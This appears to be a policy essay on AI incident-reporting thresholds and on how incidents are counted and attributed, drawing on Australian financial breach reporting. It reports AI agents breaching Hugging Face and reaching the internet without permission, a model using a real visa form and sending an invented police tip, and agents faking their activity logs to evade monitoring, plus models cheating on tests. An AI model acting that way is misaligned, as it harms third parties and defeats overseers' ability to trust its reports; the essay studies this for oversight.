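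It is debatable whether the fake police tip was outside those limits. Anthropic had not prohibited form submissions, but the definition includes implicit policies, and few operators would want their model to send invented evidence to the police. "Significant" is also open to argument. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its report "had minimal real-world impact", while the White House described the same cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The visa applications fit the definition better, because Anthropic had told the model to use a practice form and it used the real one.

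| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: three limbs that need harm | No | No | No |
| State laws: deception of the developer | Disputed; California said no | No | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Arguable | No | No |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | No | No |
| US guidance: control incident | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
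| US guidance: cybersecurity incident | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| US guidance: control near miss | No, because it was a full incident | Only if the action was not "significant" | Only if it was not a full incident |
| Wei and Heim: incident, including near misses | Yes, with harm | Yes, as a near miss | Yes, as a near miss |

The two entries are marked "doubtful" because the federal statute behind the term "cybersecurity incident" covers violations of law and of acceptable use policies as well as threats to a system. A lawyer could argue that false submissions qualify, even though the State Department and the Philadelphia police both said nobody had compromised their systems.

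The only definition in the table that clearly covers all three cases comes from a research paper. The federal guidance comes next closest, but it creates no duty to report. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI) said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. According to Hoefer, the force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into misbehaving. The guidance, by contrast, does not treat actions directed by an adversary as the primary cause of a control incident.

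### Facts that only an investigation can establish

Arnold and Llerena object both to how high the states' threshold is and to what a developer must know to apply it. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event shows increased risk, until it has investigated. They argue that incident reporting exists to produce that information, so a law should not require a developer to have it before the duty to report begins.

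Later events supported them. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation of the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs are good evidence that a model tried to undermine its developer's monitoring. The finding became public 16 days after Snow told the hearing that the breach fell below the threshold, and 37 days after OpenAI linked the breach to its own test. It shows that the answer to one part of the legal test can change after the state has stopped asking, but it doesn't prove that the breach was reportable, because the condition on catastrophic risk must also be met.

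The 15-day deadline offers little protection here because it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. If an event is reportable because it involved deception, a developer could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until it found the deception. A slow investigation would then postpone the deadline, and a company that never looked for deception might never have to report.

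The federal definition has a milder version of the same problem. An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so if hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, what the agent does next counts as instructed. When Anthropic found that a model working on random web pages had sent a tip to the police, it would have had to check what the page contained to know whether this was a control incident. This matters less while the guidance is voluntary, but if a legislature copied the definition into law, a developer that hadn't yet ruled out an attacker would have a reason to delay reporting.

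Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could teach the government or the public about risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be sufficient but not necessary for a report, and developers would report stolen weights even if no one got hurt. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the list, so that it could drop types of event once people understood them well.

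Their test does not require proof of deception, but developers must judge what outsiders would find informative, and a company may sincerely believe that outsiders would learn nothing new from an escape from a test. Of their three criteria, a failure of safety or security is the easiest to apply, because staff usually know within hours that an agent went somewhere it should not have been able to reach, even if the reason takes weeks to find.

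### Near misses and tests inside the company

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and AI firms' own disclosures. Several places already had reporting laws, so those laws were failing in some way.

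California's law applies to a developer's internal use of a frontier model, but its harm requirement excludes most internal events. An unreleased model has few chances to injure anyone, yet it may be the company's most capable model. It may also have fewer safeguards, as OpenAI's did. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use their own systems for research. If they are right, a threshold based on injuries will miss many incidents involving the strongest models.

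The argument for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters, which are so rare that a regulator that waits for them will have little to learn from. An accident shows what failed once, as Hoefer puts it, but near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. The same barrier may stop a problem nine times and fail to stop it the tenth.

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for this argument. Agents reached the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face, and at that point no outside company had suffered a breach. Under the federal guidance, the May event was at least a control near miss and arguably a full control incident. If reporting had been mandatory, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and send it to people who had no stake in continuing the test. OpenAI says that the leaders who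 handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' unauthorised communications or understand their significance, which they might have learned from a report filed in May.

A near-miss rule might also have changed nothing, because such a rule depends on the judgement of the same employees who handled the near miss. The staff who reviewed the alert in June thought the test could go on, and people who reach that conclusion may well decide there is nothing to report.

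Near misses could go through a lighter, voluntary channel. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early findings from its own tests. The federal guidance takes roughly this approach, inviting developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA after they have met their legal duties. But a developer can leave out events it finds embarrassing. Arnold and Llerena also observe that companies that volunteer more attract more scrutiny than those that say little.

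### The case for narrow thresholds

Reports take time to write, and the people who can write them during an incident are often busy trying to stop it. A wide definition also covers many events. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Most such attempts are harmless shortcuts. If developers had to report each one as a near miss, a state emergency office with few AI specialists could receive thousands of reports about models looking up answers and overlook the one about a model that broke into another company.

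Vague duties cause a different problem. A company that risks a penalty for failing to report needs to know in advance which events the duty covers, and words like "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" don't make that clear. Cautious companies would report everything, while others would report little and defend their interpretation if challenged, so their reports would differ because their lawyers read the duty differently.

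This is a good argument against vague thresholds, but a narrow threshold can also be vague. The fourth part of California's definition covers very few events, yet lawyers still cannot say with confidence whether it covers the best-known AI incident of 2026.

The state has powers besides mandatory reporting, as a defender of narrow thresholds could point out, but it can sue only over events it knows about. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, claiming a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". This breach became public because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI chose to identify itself.

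The burden also depends on what a report must contain. Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers can reasonably require reports on a wide range of events when the form is as short as the states' forms, and can limit more demanding disclosures to narrow categories. Developers could include less urgent events in a periodic report. For urgent ones, they could send a simple notice, then a full account once the incident was over.

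OpenAI has asked California to widen its law by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Although the request concerns monitoring, its wording would also make a fairly clear reporting threshold. It would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of deception, but not the visa applications or the police tip, because the models in those cases used forms that were open to anyone. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its own recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers.

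### A threshold set by numbers

ASIC's exemption for small breaches reduces the number of low-value reports without adding vague wording to the rules. Its first proposal, in February 2025, mainly covered breaches of the rules on misleading conduct and of provisions that carry civil penalties. A firm would not have to report such a breach if it fixed the problem and paid any compensation within 30 days, and if the breach affected no more than five consumers and cost them no more than A$500 in total.

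Five professional bodies answered that the limits were too tight. According to Ford (2025), in *ASIC expands reportable situations relief following industry feedback*, they called the time and money firms spent on immaterial matters a "significant waste" and said many such reports gave ASIC very little intelligence. They asked ASIC to double the limits on consumers and losses, and it did. They also asked for the period to start when a firm identified the breach, because financial advisers usually learn of a breach later, from a complaint or an audit of client files. ASIC extended the period to 60 days but still counted it from the day the breach first occurred.

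A compliance officer can apply these limits without deciding whether a breach was "significant". An Australian firm must report a breach unless it can show that it meets every condition of the relief. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer that is unsure whether a model deceived it can argue that it doesn't have to report.

Reporting thresholds based only on customers affected and losses would suit AI badly. The visa applications cost almost nothing, yet they showed that a model would switch to a real form when a practice one failed. The time limit is more promising. Anthropic found the police tip 72 days after the model sent it, so a rule with ASIC's 60-day limit would have required a report, even though the tip affected only one police department and did it little harm. California's deadline starts only at discovery, so if the tip had been reportable there, Anthropic could have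 filed on time despite not knowing about it for ten weeks.

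## What an incident count measures

A threshold is only one of the things that determine how many reports a regulator receives. The total also depends on how many events happen, how many of them the firm detects, and how many it puts into each report:

*reports = events × share detected × share that meet the threshold ÷ average number of events per report*

The regulator usually sees only the number of reports. If it rises, any of the four terms on the right could be responsible.

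Suppose two AI developers each have 200 events in a year, all serious enough to report. Developer A monitors its models closely, detects 160 of the events and files a report on each. Developer B detects 60 and groups them into six reports.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 200 |
| Events detected | 160 | 60 |
| Events per report | 1 | 10 |
| Reports filed | 160 | 6 |
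| Events missed | 40 | 140 |

A and B had the same number of failures, but A filed about 27 times as many reports, so it looks much worse. Most of the gap comes from grouping. A detected 2.7 times as many failures, while B put ten times as many into each report. If B had to report each failure separately, A would still have 2.7 times as many reports. No filing rule could close that remaining gap, because B can't report failures it never noticed.

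The same problem affects one developer's figures over time. If B bought better monitoring and detected 160 events the next year, its reports would rise from 6 to 16 with no change in how its models behaved.

### One report, many events

In ASIC's example, a routine review of 1,000 loan applications found failures in 17 files. The bank may cover them in one report or in 17. Any similar failures in files outside the review would not be counted.

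A firm can also add to a report after filing it. In another of ASIC's examples, a firm reports that a system fault overcharged a customer, and the fault overcharges 25 more people before the firm can stop it. The firm may add all 25 in an update to the original report, so the published total stays at one.

Firms have some freedom to decide which events are similar enough to group in one report. If five employees misquote loan limits, interest rates, fees and eligibility rules, their firm may treat these as one kind of mistake, because all concern the terms of its credit products. But an insurer that finds both underpaid claims and wrongly applied excesses after a natural disaster must file at least two reports. In the most extreme of ASIC's cases, a firm reported account-opening errors that had continued for eight years and affected more than 100,000 clients; today these errors could appear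 on the dashboard as a single report.

Firms state on the reporting form how many reportable events each report covers, but ASIC does not publish the answers, partly because firms have calculated them in different ways. The Customer Owned Banking Association (COBA), which represents mutual banks and credit unions, told ASIC in *ASIC consultation on reportable situations and complaints data dashboards* (2025) that some institutions report an event affecting several customers as a single instance, while others count each affected customer. A fault that overcharged 1,000 people could therefore count as one event at one bank and 1,000 at another.

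ASIC instead publishes the number of reports, which it can count without relying on each firm's arithmetic, but this only measures how many forms firms submitted.

### Why the Australian totals move

The 11,838 reports from the year to June 2026 came from 18.4 per cent of financial services licensees and 4.0 per cent of credit licensees. In ASIC's figures, 76 per cent of financial services licensees with revenue of at least A$1 billion filed at least one report, compared with 18 per cent of those with less than A$50 million. The 54 largest credit licensees that reported filed more than 90 per cent of the reports from credit licensees.

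The total was almost unchanged from the previous year's 12,001 reports, but two opposite changes may have offset each other. The relief for small breaches should have reduced the number of reports, while the number of financial services licensees that filed at least one rose from 930 to 1,195.

A much larger change came in 2023–24, when reports fell by 27 per cent to 12,298. ASIC attributes the fall mainly to large firms starting to group more events into each report and to a rule change in October 2023 that exempted some breaches of the law on misleading conduct. Reports dropped from 3,850 in the last quarter of 2023 to 2,461 in the next. Neither reason implies that firms were making fewer mistakes, and the number of firms reporting rose by 10 per cent.

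A few firms can change the national figure by filing differently, because they lodge most of the reports. In 2023–24, 21 licensees lodged 62 per cent of all reports, about 360 each, while just over half of the firms that reported did so only once. If those 21 had combined their reports in pairs, the total would have fallen by another 31 per cent, which is more than the actual fall.

### Firms that report nothing

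In 2024, 42 per cent of Australian insurance brokers told the Insurance Brokers Code Compliance Committee, which monitors their industry code, that they had no breaches or complaints. The committee's *Rise in breach reports signals progress* (2025) treats this as a warning sign, since a firm that reports zero may not be looking hard enough. The following year's data covered 5,417 breaches affecting 14,842 clients, and the committee's *Brokers urged to strengthen renewal processes* again cautions that a zero does not prove perfect compliance.

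Some evidence suggests that the committee is right. It contacted 134 brokers, about a third of those signed up to the code, to check their data. More brokers then reported breaches, according to Insurance Business' *IBCCC highlights major wins in strengthening compliance and transparency*, although some of the larger ones still reported none. The brokers' association, NIBA, says the share reporting breaches rose from 58 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2025. According to Cueto's *NIBA welcomes rise in breach reporting*, of six brokers that reported no breaches in 2024, five reported some the next year. That is suggestive, but six is a small fraction of the brokers that had reported none, and it isn't clear how they were chosen.

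The body that monitors the separate code for mutual banks and credit unions is blunter. It calls zero breaches "highly unlikely" and questions the monitoring systems of institutions that keep reporting none, as quoted in Banking Day's *Customer owned bank breach reporting not up to scratch*. In 2020–21, 15 of the 57 institutions reported none. One was unsure how to identify breaches and another reviewed its data only once a year, according to Banking Day's *Customer owned banks told to meet code commitments*. Nearly all the institutions that reported zero were small, with under A$500 million in assets according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Customer Owned Banking Code Compliance Committee releases Annual Data Report*. They typically had only one way of finding breaches, usually a register of breaches and complaints.

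Some firms that report no breaches probably had none. A practitioner quoted in Money Management's *Small AFSLs on the rise but breach reporting low* says that small, well-run firms giving low-risk advice to a limited number of clients have few reportable events in a typical year. This is more plausible under ASIC's regime, which mainly covers significant breaches, than under the brokers' code, which counts even a late renewal notice. If breaches occur independently, a firm that averages three reportable breaches a year will have none in about one year in twenty, and a firm that averages one every two years will have none in about six years out of ten.

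For AI, the meaning of a zero count would therefore depend heavily on the reporting threshold. Few events qualify as critical safety incidents under the state laws, so a developer's having no reports is unremarkable and is little evidence about the quality of its monitoring. But if a developer ran thousands of agents for a year and recorded no control incidents or near misses, there would be reason to question its monitoring.

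A change in the count is no easier to interpret than a zero. When mutual banks and credit unions reported more breaches in 2022–23, and the number reporting none fell from 13 to four, the Customer Owned Banking Code Compliance Committee's *Customer-owned banks urged to continue to improve reporting practices* (2024) took this as a sign of better reporting. When breaches fell by 26 per cent the next year, the committee's *Customer owned banks reduce breaches but must remain focused on lending obligations* (2025) attributed the fall to stronger compliance. Both readings may be correct, but the counts alone don't establish either. The chair of the brokers' committee, Oscar Shub, has said that brokers should report the problems they find and that those problems should also become less common. A count that rises and then falls would fit both aims, but it would also fit a firm that looked hard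 for problems for a year and then stopped looking as hard.

A second source of data can help in interpreting an incident count. General insurers reported 11 per cent fewer breaches of their commitments to vulnerable customers in 2024–25. Over the same period, complaints about the treatment of these customers rose by 70 per cent, against 30 per cent for complaints overall, according to Insurance News' *Breach breakdown*. Complaints have their own biases, but anyone looking only at the breach count would have seen an improvement.

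### How much a self-reported count can miss

To measure what firms leave out, researchers need an independent list of the same events. Michigan has one for serious workplace injuries. Employers there must tell the state's workplace safety agency within 24 hours when an injury at work puts someone in hospital overnight, with exceptions such as car crashes. Separately, all 134 of the state's hospitals report work-related admissions. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched the two sets of records for 2016 to 2018 by worker's name, company, date and type of injury.

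The two lists together contained 2,887 hospitalised workers. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 44 per cent. The hospitals' list was also incomplete. It had 2,238 workers, including only 611 of those whom employers had reported, and lacked the other 649.

The 44 per cent figure probably overstates the share of cases that employers reported, because it leaves out workers who were on neither list. Employers had reported 27 per cent of the hospitals' cases. If the two lists were independent, employers should also have reported about 27 per cent of all cases, which gives a rough total of 4,600 hospitalisations (1,260 × 2,238 ÷ 611). But an injury conspicuous enough to reach one list was probably more likely to reach the other, in which case the true number would be higher.

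Employers also filed 257 reports of events that did not belong in the data, such as heart attacks, car crashes and emergency visits without an overnight stay. About one report in six was invalid, and more than half of the known valid cases were missing. Companies with at least 250 employees were significantly more likely to comply, and those with ten or fewer were less likely, so a ranking based on employers' reports would make small companies look safer than they were.

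The second list also helps show whether a trend is real, which employers' reports alone cannot do. Valid reports from employers rose by 31 per cent between 2016 and 2018, while known hospitalisations rose by 22 per cent, so most of the increase was probably real.

Michigan may not be an outlier. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017) note in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* that estimates of the share of cases missed by the main US employer survey of workplace injuries range from 20 to 70 per cent.

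An investigation of US hospitals shows how events are lost at each stage. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about 266 of the harm events it had identified in a sample of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Hospitals' own systems had missed 49 per cent, and for another 16 per cent it was unclear whether they had been captured, according to Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* links this to narrow definitions. Hospitals had clearly recorded the remaining 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's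 *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

AI developers might be better or worse at reporting than Michigan's employers. There are few of them and most are large, and in Michigan large companies complied best. But an employer will almost certainly notice that a worker is in hospital, whereas a developer may have to search millions of records to learn that an agent did something it shouldn't have. AI also has no equivalent of the hospitals' list. The closest substitute may be reports from the companies and agencies that AI agents affect, which is how the Hugging Face breach first became known.

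### Counting rules for AI incidents

An AI incident-reporting regime can require developers to count events in the same way, even though it can't make them detect every event. To do that, its rules must specify what counts as one incident, when developers may group events, which date determines an event's reporting period, and how to treat revisions.

Events, affected parties, model runs and causes could each serve as the unit, and they give very different totals for the same facts.

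| Unit | Anthropic's visa applications | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 20 submissions | 1 intrusion, or 41 if each server counts |
| Affected party | 1 government department | Hugging Face and other third parties |
| Model run | Up to 20 | Depends on whether each agent counts as a run |
| Cause | Probably 1 | 1 or several, depending on the investigation |

Counting affected parties would leave out an incident in which an agent escaped its test environment but harmed nobody. Software can easily count model runs, but their number grows with use, and a single task may involve hundreds of agents. Counting causes would help most in preventing a repeat, but a developer rarely knows the cause when it files its first report.

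The event is probably the best main unit, provided the rule states where one event ends and the next begins. The rule could define an event as one continuous series of actions by an agent, or by a group of agents working on the same task. The breach of Hugging Face would then probably count as one event, and the visa applications would count as one event per separate task. The form could ask for the other three numbers in separate fields. A reader who doesn't know the unit can learn little from a figure like the California attorney general's 80 known incidents.

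ASIC's grouping test, which requires similar conduct and the same root cause, would be too loose for AI because a developer could blame almost every failure of a model on its training and file one report for the whole year. A stricter rule might allow grouping only when the events involve the same model version, kind of action and setup, and fall within a fixed period such as a week. Each report would still have to state how many events it covers. If an automated monitor found thousands of near-identical events, the developer could estimate the number from a sample and describe its method.

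The regulator could then publish the number of events as well as the number of reports. In the hypothetical example, the event counts would be 160 for A and 60 for B. This still favours the worse detector, but by much less than 160 to 6.

The number of incidents in a quarter depends on which date is used, because events often come to light late. If Anthropic had told a regulator about the false murder tip on the day it told the police, the tip would count in the third quarter by date of occurrence or discovery, but in the fourth by date of report.

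ASIC's use of the original filing date is simple to apply, but it means the annual total reflects when firms reported breaches rather than when the breaches occurred. In 2023–24, firms took a median of 73 days, and an average of 415, to start an investigation after the first instance of a breach (ASIC). Sorting by date of occurrence would always make the latest period look too good, because firms have yet to find some of its events. An AI regime could collect all three dates, using the report date for its headline total and the occurrence date for studying older periods.

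Revisions can be large enough to change the apparent trend. The committee that monitors the general insurers' code first reported 67,394 breaches in 2023–24, a fall of 13 per cent that it called encouraging, according to NIBA's *General Insurance Code Governance Committee Releases Annual Data Report*. One insurer then said it had over-reported 9,009 breaches. That cut the total to 58,385, according to Insurance News' *Insurers scolded as claims handling breaches soar*, and made the fall 25 per cent. The 70,325 breaches in 2024–25 were a rise of about 20 per cent on the corrected figure but 4 per cent on the original.

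Events can also enter the count long after the first report. Firms first filed 1,126 of the reports in ASIC's 2023–24 total, about 9 per cent, as unfinished investigations, which do not count until the firm confirms a significant breach. Something similar could happen under the state AI laws if an investigation found months later that a model had deceived its developer. A rule should specify whether such an event counts in the period of the first notice or the period of the finding.

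It should also require the regulator to keep the figures it first published, because the figures for older years include more updates. Financial firms initially reported A$448 million in customer losses for 2022–23, and a further year of updates raised that to more than A$629 million. The first figure for 2023–24 was A$286 million. Losses appear to have fallen by more than half if that figure is compared with the updated one for 2022–23, but ASIC's first figures for the two years show a fall of 36 per cent.

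## Root causes and the answer "human error"

Firms must also explain why each failure happened. In Australian financial services, by far the most common explanation is that an employee made a mistake, which firms record as "human error", "staff error" or "staff negligence or error", depending on the form. The bodies that monitor the banking and insurance codes both doubt that employee mistakes explain as much as firms claim. ASIC also doubts this, and changed its guidance in 2023 partly for that reason.

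### Root causes and their neighbours

ASIC defines a root cause as the underlying cause of a breach, which leaves open how far back a firm has to trace the causes. A root cause differs from the proximate cause, which is the last act or failure before the event. It also differs from a contributing factor, which is a condition that made the event more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it.

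Suppose a lending officer approves a home loan without checking the customer's living expenses, and the customer can't keep up the repayments. The skipped check is the proximate cause. If the officer was trying to finish a dozen applications before a public holiday, the rush was a contributing factor, since most officers in a hurry still do the check. The root cause is whatever let the bank approve a loan without the check. If the bank disciplines the officer and changes nothing else, another officer can make the same mistake.

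The example is invented but typical. The Adviser reported that the BCCC found that in some of the lending breaches of late 2025, staff had missed or bypassed required steps before moving an application forward.

### When to stop asking why

An investigator can ask "why?" of any answer, including the last one. In the loan example, the questions might run as follows.

| Question | Answer | ASIC category if the bank stops here |
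|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank approve the loan? | The officer skipped the expenses check | Staff negligence or error |
| Why did the officer skip it? | Nobody had shown the officer how to do it in the new software | Inadequate supervision or lack of staff training |
| Why could the application go ahead anyway? | The software accepted a blank field | System deficiency |
| Why did it accept a blank field? | The bank lost a compulsory prompt when it replaced its old lending system | Failed change initiative |
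| Why did nobody notice? | No procedure required anyone to test the controls after a software change | Policy or process deficiency |
| Why was there no such procedure? | Senior managers cared more about the launch date | Possibly "other" |

Every answer in the table is true, and a compliance officer could defend any of the categories. The causes also go back further than the table, because the managers and the board had reasons for wanting an early launch. Something other than the facts therefore has to determine where the bank stops tracing them.

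Habit often determines where the search for causes ends. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that people tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause for which they know a cure. An employee's carelessness is a very familiar cause, and banks know how to respond to it with training.

A firm could adopt a stricter but workable rule, which is to keep looking until it finds a cause whose repair would have prevented the failure whichever employee was doing the job. In the loan example, the bank would have to trace the failure at least as far back as the blank field. Letting the firm stop at the first cause it can fix isn't strict enough, because it can always retrain the officer. Requiring it to find the deepest cause within its control may be too strict, since most reports would then end at senior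 management or "culture", and a regulator could not use them to tell a software fault from a staffing shortage.

ASIC has not set a general rule of this kind. According to *ASIC updates breach reporting guidance for AFS and credit licensees* (Batten, Pradhan and colleagues, 2023), ASIC's 2023 changes treat an investigation as complete only once the firm has determined the root cause or causes and identified all affected clients and all instances of the problem. A firm that names an officer's mistake as the root cause and looks no further can sincerely believe it has met that standard. An AI developer could do the same by reporting that the model made a mistake.

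### Whether there is a root cause to find

Some researchers think the search for a root cause is itself misguided. Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from other high-risk industries, and Peerally and colleagues (2017), in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, argue that the name misleads investigators into expecting to find one cause, or a small number of them. Failures in hospitals usually come from many conditions acting together, and a team that has to name a root cause tends to produce a simple, linear story. Peerally and colleagues also criticise hospitals for often using local teams that lack specialist training and investigating each incident separately, so that patterns across hospitals go unnoticed.

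According to this criticism, the loan failure required the rush, the missing training and the blank field together. If any one of them had been absent, the officer would probably have done the check. Calling one of them the root cause is therefore a decision about what to fix, but the report presents it as a discovery.

Defenders of root cause analysis concede much of this. The US National Patient Safety Foundation tried to fix the method in *RCA²* (2015), which accepts that the term wrongly implies a single cause. The foundation added "actions" to the name, hence the "squared", because an analysis is worth little if nothing changes afterwards. *RCA²* also requires investigators to identify a preceding cause for every human error. Under that rule, the investigations behind the Australian data could not have stopped at the officer's error.

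There is also the practical reply that a bank has to fix something promptly. A manager can't tell where to start from an account in which every factor contributed to every other, and a regulator can't aggregate several thousand such accounts.

The simplest version of the criticism doesn't apply to ASIC's form, because firms can tick several causes. But the ticks don't show how the causes are related. A firm that ticks both "staff negligence or error" and "system deficiency" might mean that the software let a mistake through, that the software gave staff wrong information, or that two unrelated things went wrong. Readers could tell these apart only from the free text, which ASIC doesn't publish.

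### The banks' figures

Banks reporting under their code attribute the highest shares of breaches to human error. The figures below come from the Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee for 2017–18, Banking Day for 2018–19, Kavanagh's *Banks' code compliance under fire* for 2019–20, and MPA's *BCCC flags concerning rise in banks' breaches of financial support obligations* for 2023.

| Period | Share of breaches | Wording |
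|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 93% | "Involved" human error |
| 2018–19 | 91% | Human error identified as "the cause" |
| 2019–20 | 70% | Caused by human error "alone" |
| January–June 2023 | 81% | Human error "alone responsible" |

The drop to 70 per cent could mean that banks had begun to look for causes beyond the individual employee, but it could also reflect a revised code with additional obligations, which took effect in 2019, and the six more banks that signed up. Reported breaches rose by 160 per cent to 40,000, and one large bank accounted for 16,958 of them. The way that bank classified causes could have lowered the overall share on its own. If it attributed half of its breaches to human error alone, and the other banks attributed 85 per cent of theirs to it, the combined share would be 70 per cent.

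The wording also changed, since "alone" leaves out breaches in which human error was one of several causes. This change probably explains less of the 20-point drop than it seems to. Banks gave more than one cause for only 2.4 per cent of breaches in 2017–18, so human error must have been the sole cause of at least 90 per cent. The new wording could account for the drop only if banks had started to record second causes far more often. They may have done so, which would be a welcome change in reporting, but it would not mean that their staff made fewer mistakes.

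Banks put about 14,000 breaches down to human error one year (91 per cent of roughly 15,400) and 28,000 the next (70 per cent of 40,000). Such breaches therefore roughly doubled in number, even though their share of the total fell.

The share was higher again by 2023, although the word "alone" in the description of that figure may just mean "by itself, of the top three causes". The Banking Code Compliance Committee (2023), which published the figure, also warned that it suspected some banks of underreporting, and the causes of any breaches they left out are unknown.

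The 93 per cent figure covers only the 7,477 breaches for which banks gave details, and 4,874 of these came from one of the four largest banks. But the other banks also usually blamed human error. Even if that one bank had blamed it for every breach, the share at the others would have been close to 80 per cent. The monitor's criteria for choosing which breaches to ask about also skew the sample towards repeated mistakes, for which blaming only the employee is least convincing.

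### ASIC's figures

Staff negligence or error appeared in 68 per cent of the reports ASIC received in 2022–23 and in 60 per cent the following year. Policy or process deficiency was next, at 9 per cent in both years, followed by system deficiency at 7 per cent in both.

ASIC attributes part of the fall to its October 2023 exemption, which covered many breaches in which one customer received wrong information and lost no money. Reports of breaches affecting a single customer fell from 58 to 45 per cent of the total. An individual slip is the most natural explanation for such breaches, so removing them lowers the staff-error share even if no firm changes how it investigates.

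A rough calculation supports this reading. The shares imply that staff-error reports fell by some 4,000, from about 11,400 in the first year to 7,400 in the second. Total reports fell by about 4,500, so staff-error reports account for around nine-tenths of the decline. If firms had been investigating more thoroughly, more reports should have named systems and processes. The number of those reports fell instead, because their shares stayed the same while the total shrank by a quarter.

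ASIC now publishes the causes for later years in the interactive charts on its dashboard. The 2025–26 share is harder to compare with earlier ones because the June 2025 relief exempted more small breaches that firms fix quickly. Individual slips are probably common among these breaches too, so the share could fall again for the same reason.

In ASIC's first nine months of data, to June 2022, firms blamed staff negligence or error in more than 5,000 of about 8,000 reports. Dew (2022), in *Why is there so much 'human error' in breaches?*, quotes ASIC's finding that staff error was the only cause in 55 per cent of the reports where the firm had seen similar breaches before or had grouped several breaches together. Staff error may fully explain a single wrong figure in a letter, but a firm that gives it as the only cause when the same mistake keeps recurring has probably missed something.

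### The monitors' complaint

The BCCC has made this point for years. Banking Day reports its finding that banks often treat human error as the default cause and don't establish what lies behind it. The committee based the finding on research it commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, including an industry survey. Cancelling a direct debit, for example, is a simple request for the customer, but at some banks it could pass through several people and sign-offs, each another chance for a mistake. New products usually came with checklists to reduce staff error, but older systems did not always have them.

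The committee later told banks again not to use human error as an excuse, according to Banking Day's *BCCC highlights need for better privacy safeguards*. Many banks still attributed most of their breaches in the second half of 2025 to staff error. The committee concluded in 2026 that this label often shows where a bank found a breach, and not necessarily why it happened. It drew on the banks' own descriptions, in which compliance often depended on "individual staff judgement, memory or manual action", as quoted in The Adviser. Gaps in skills or knowledge explained 10 per cent of staff-related breaches, and almost half of those gaps concerned vulnerable customers. In a smaller group, a faulty process, such as manual processing or a badly set-up system, had contributed to the mistake.

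The committee's conclusion is plausible, but its evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. Staff errors will always cluster in manual steps, because staff don't perform the automated ones, so the clustering alone can't show that the process was badly designed. To show that, the committee would need to know how often staff get the same step wrong at banks that have designed it differently, but the banks' descriptions of individual breaches don't include error rates.

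General insurers likewise attributed 54,157 of their 70,325 code breaches in 2024–25 (77 per cent) to staff negligence or error, which was the top cause for the fifth year in a row, according to Insurance News. They attributed 7 per cent to inadequate staffing and 6 per cent to deficient policies or processes. The insurers' committee objected that many of the cases blamed on staff involved large numbers of repeated breaches, which usually indicate a problem in the system. Its chair, Veronique Ingram, said that insurers "cannot simply report breaches and dismiss them as human error" and then report the same ones a year later, as quoted in Insurance News' *‘Don’t just blame your staff for code breaches’*.

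The committee has a good example in claims handling. Insurers promise to update customers on their claims at least every 20 business days. They broke that promise 18,350 times in 2024–25, up from 10,989 the year before, and a rise of two-thirds is hard to attribute to individual forgetfulness. When the committee asked how late insurers had been in meeting their claims deadlines, only 19 of the 45 could answer. An insurer that can't say how long a delay lasted is poorly placed to explain what caused it.

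### What ASIC changed in 2023

After its first results, ASIC said it would explain when firms could properly choose staff error, for example only after they had ruled out other underlying causes. It released the new guidance in April 2023. According to Batten and colleagues, ASIC explained each category in the root-cause list and asked firms to include details of why the event occurred in their description. Changes to the online form followed in May.

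Firms could tick more than one cause, so a bank could record both the officer's mistake and the blank field, but firms would not necessarily look for a second cause just because they were allowed to give one.

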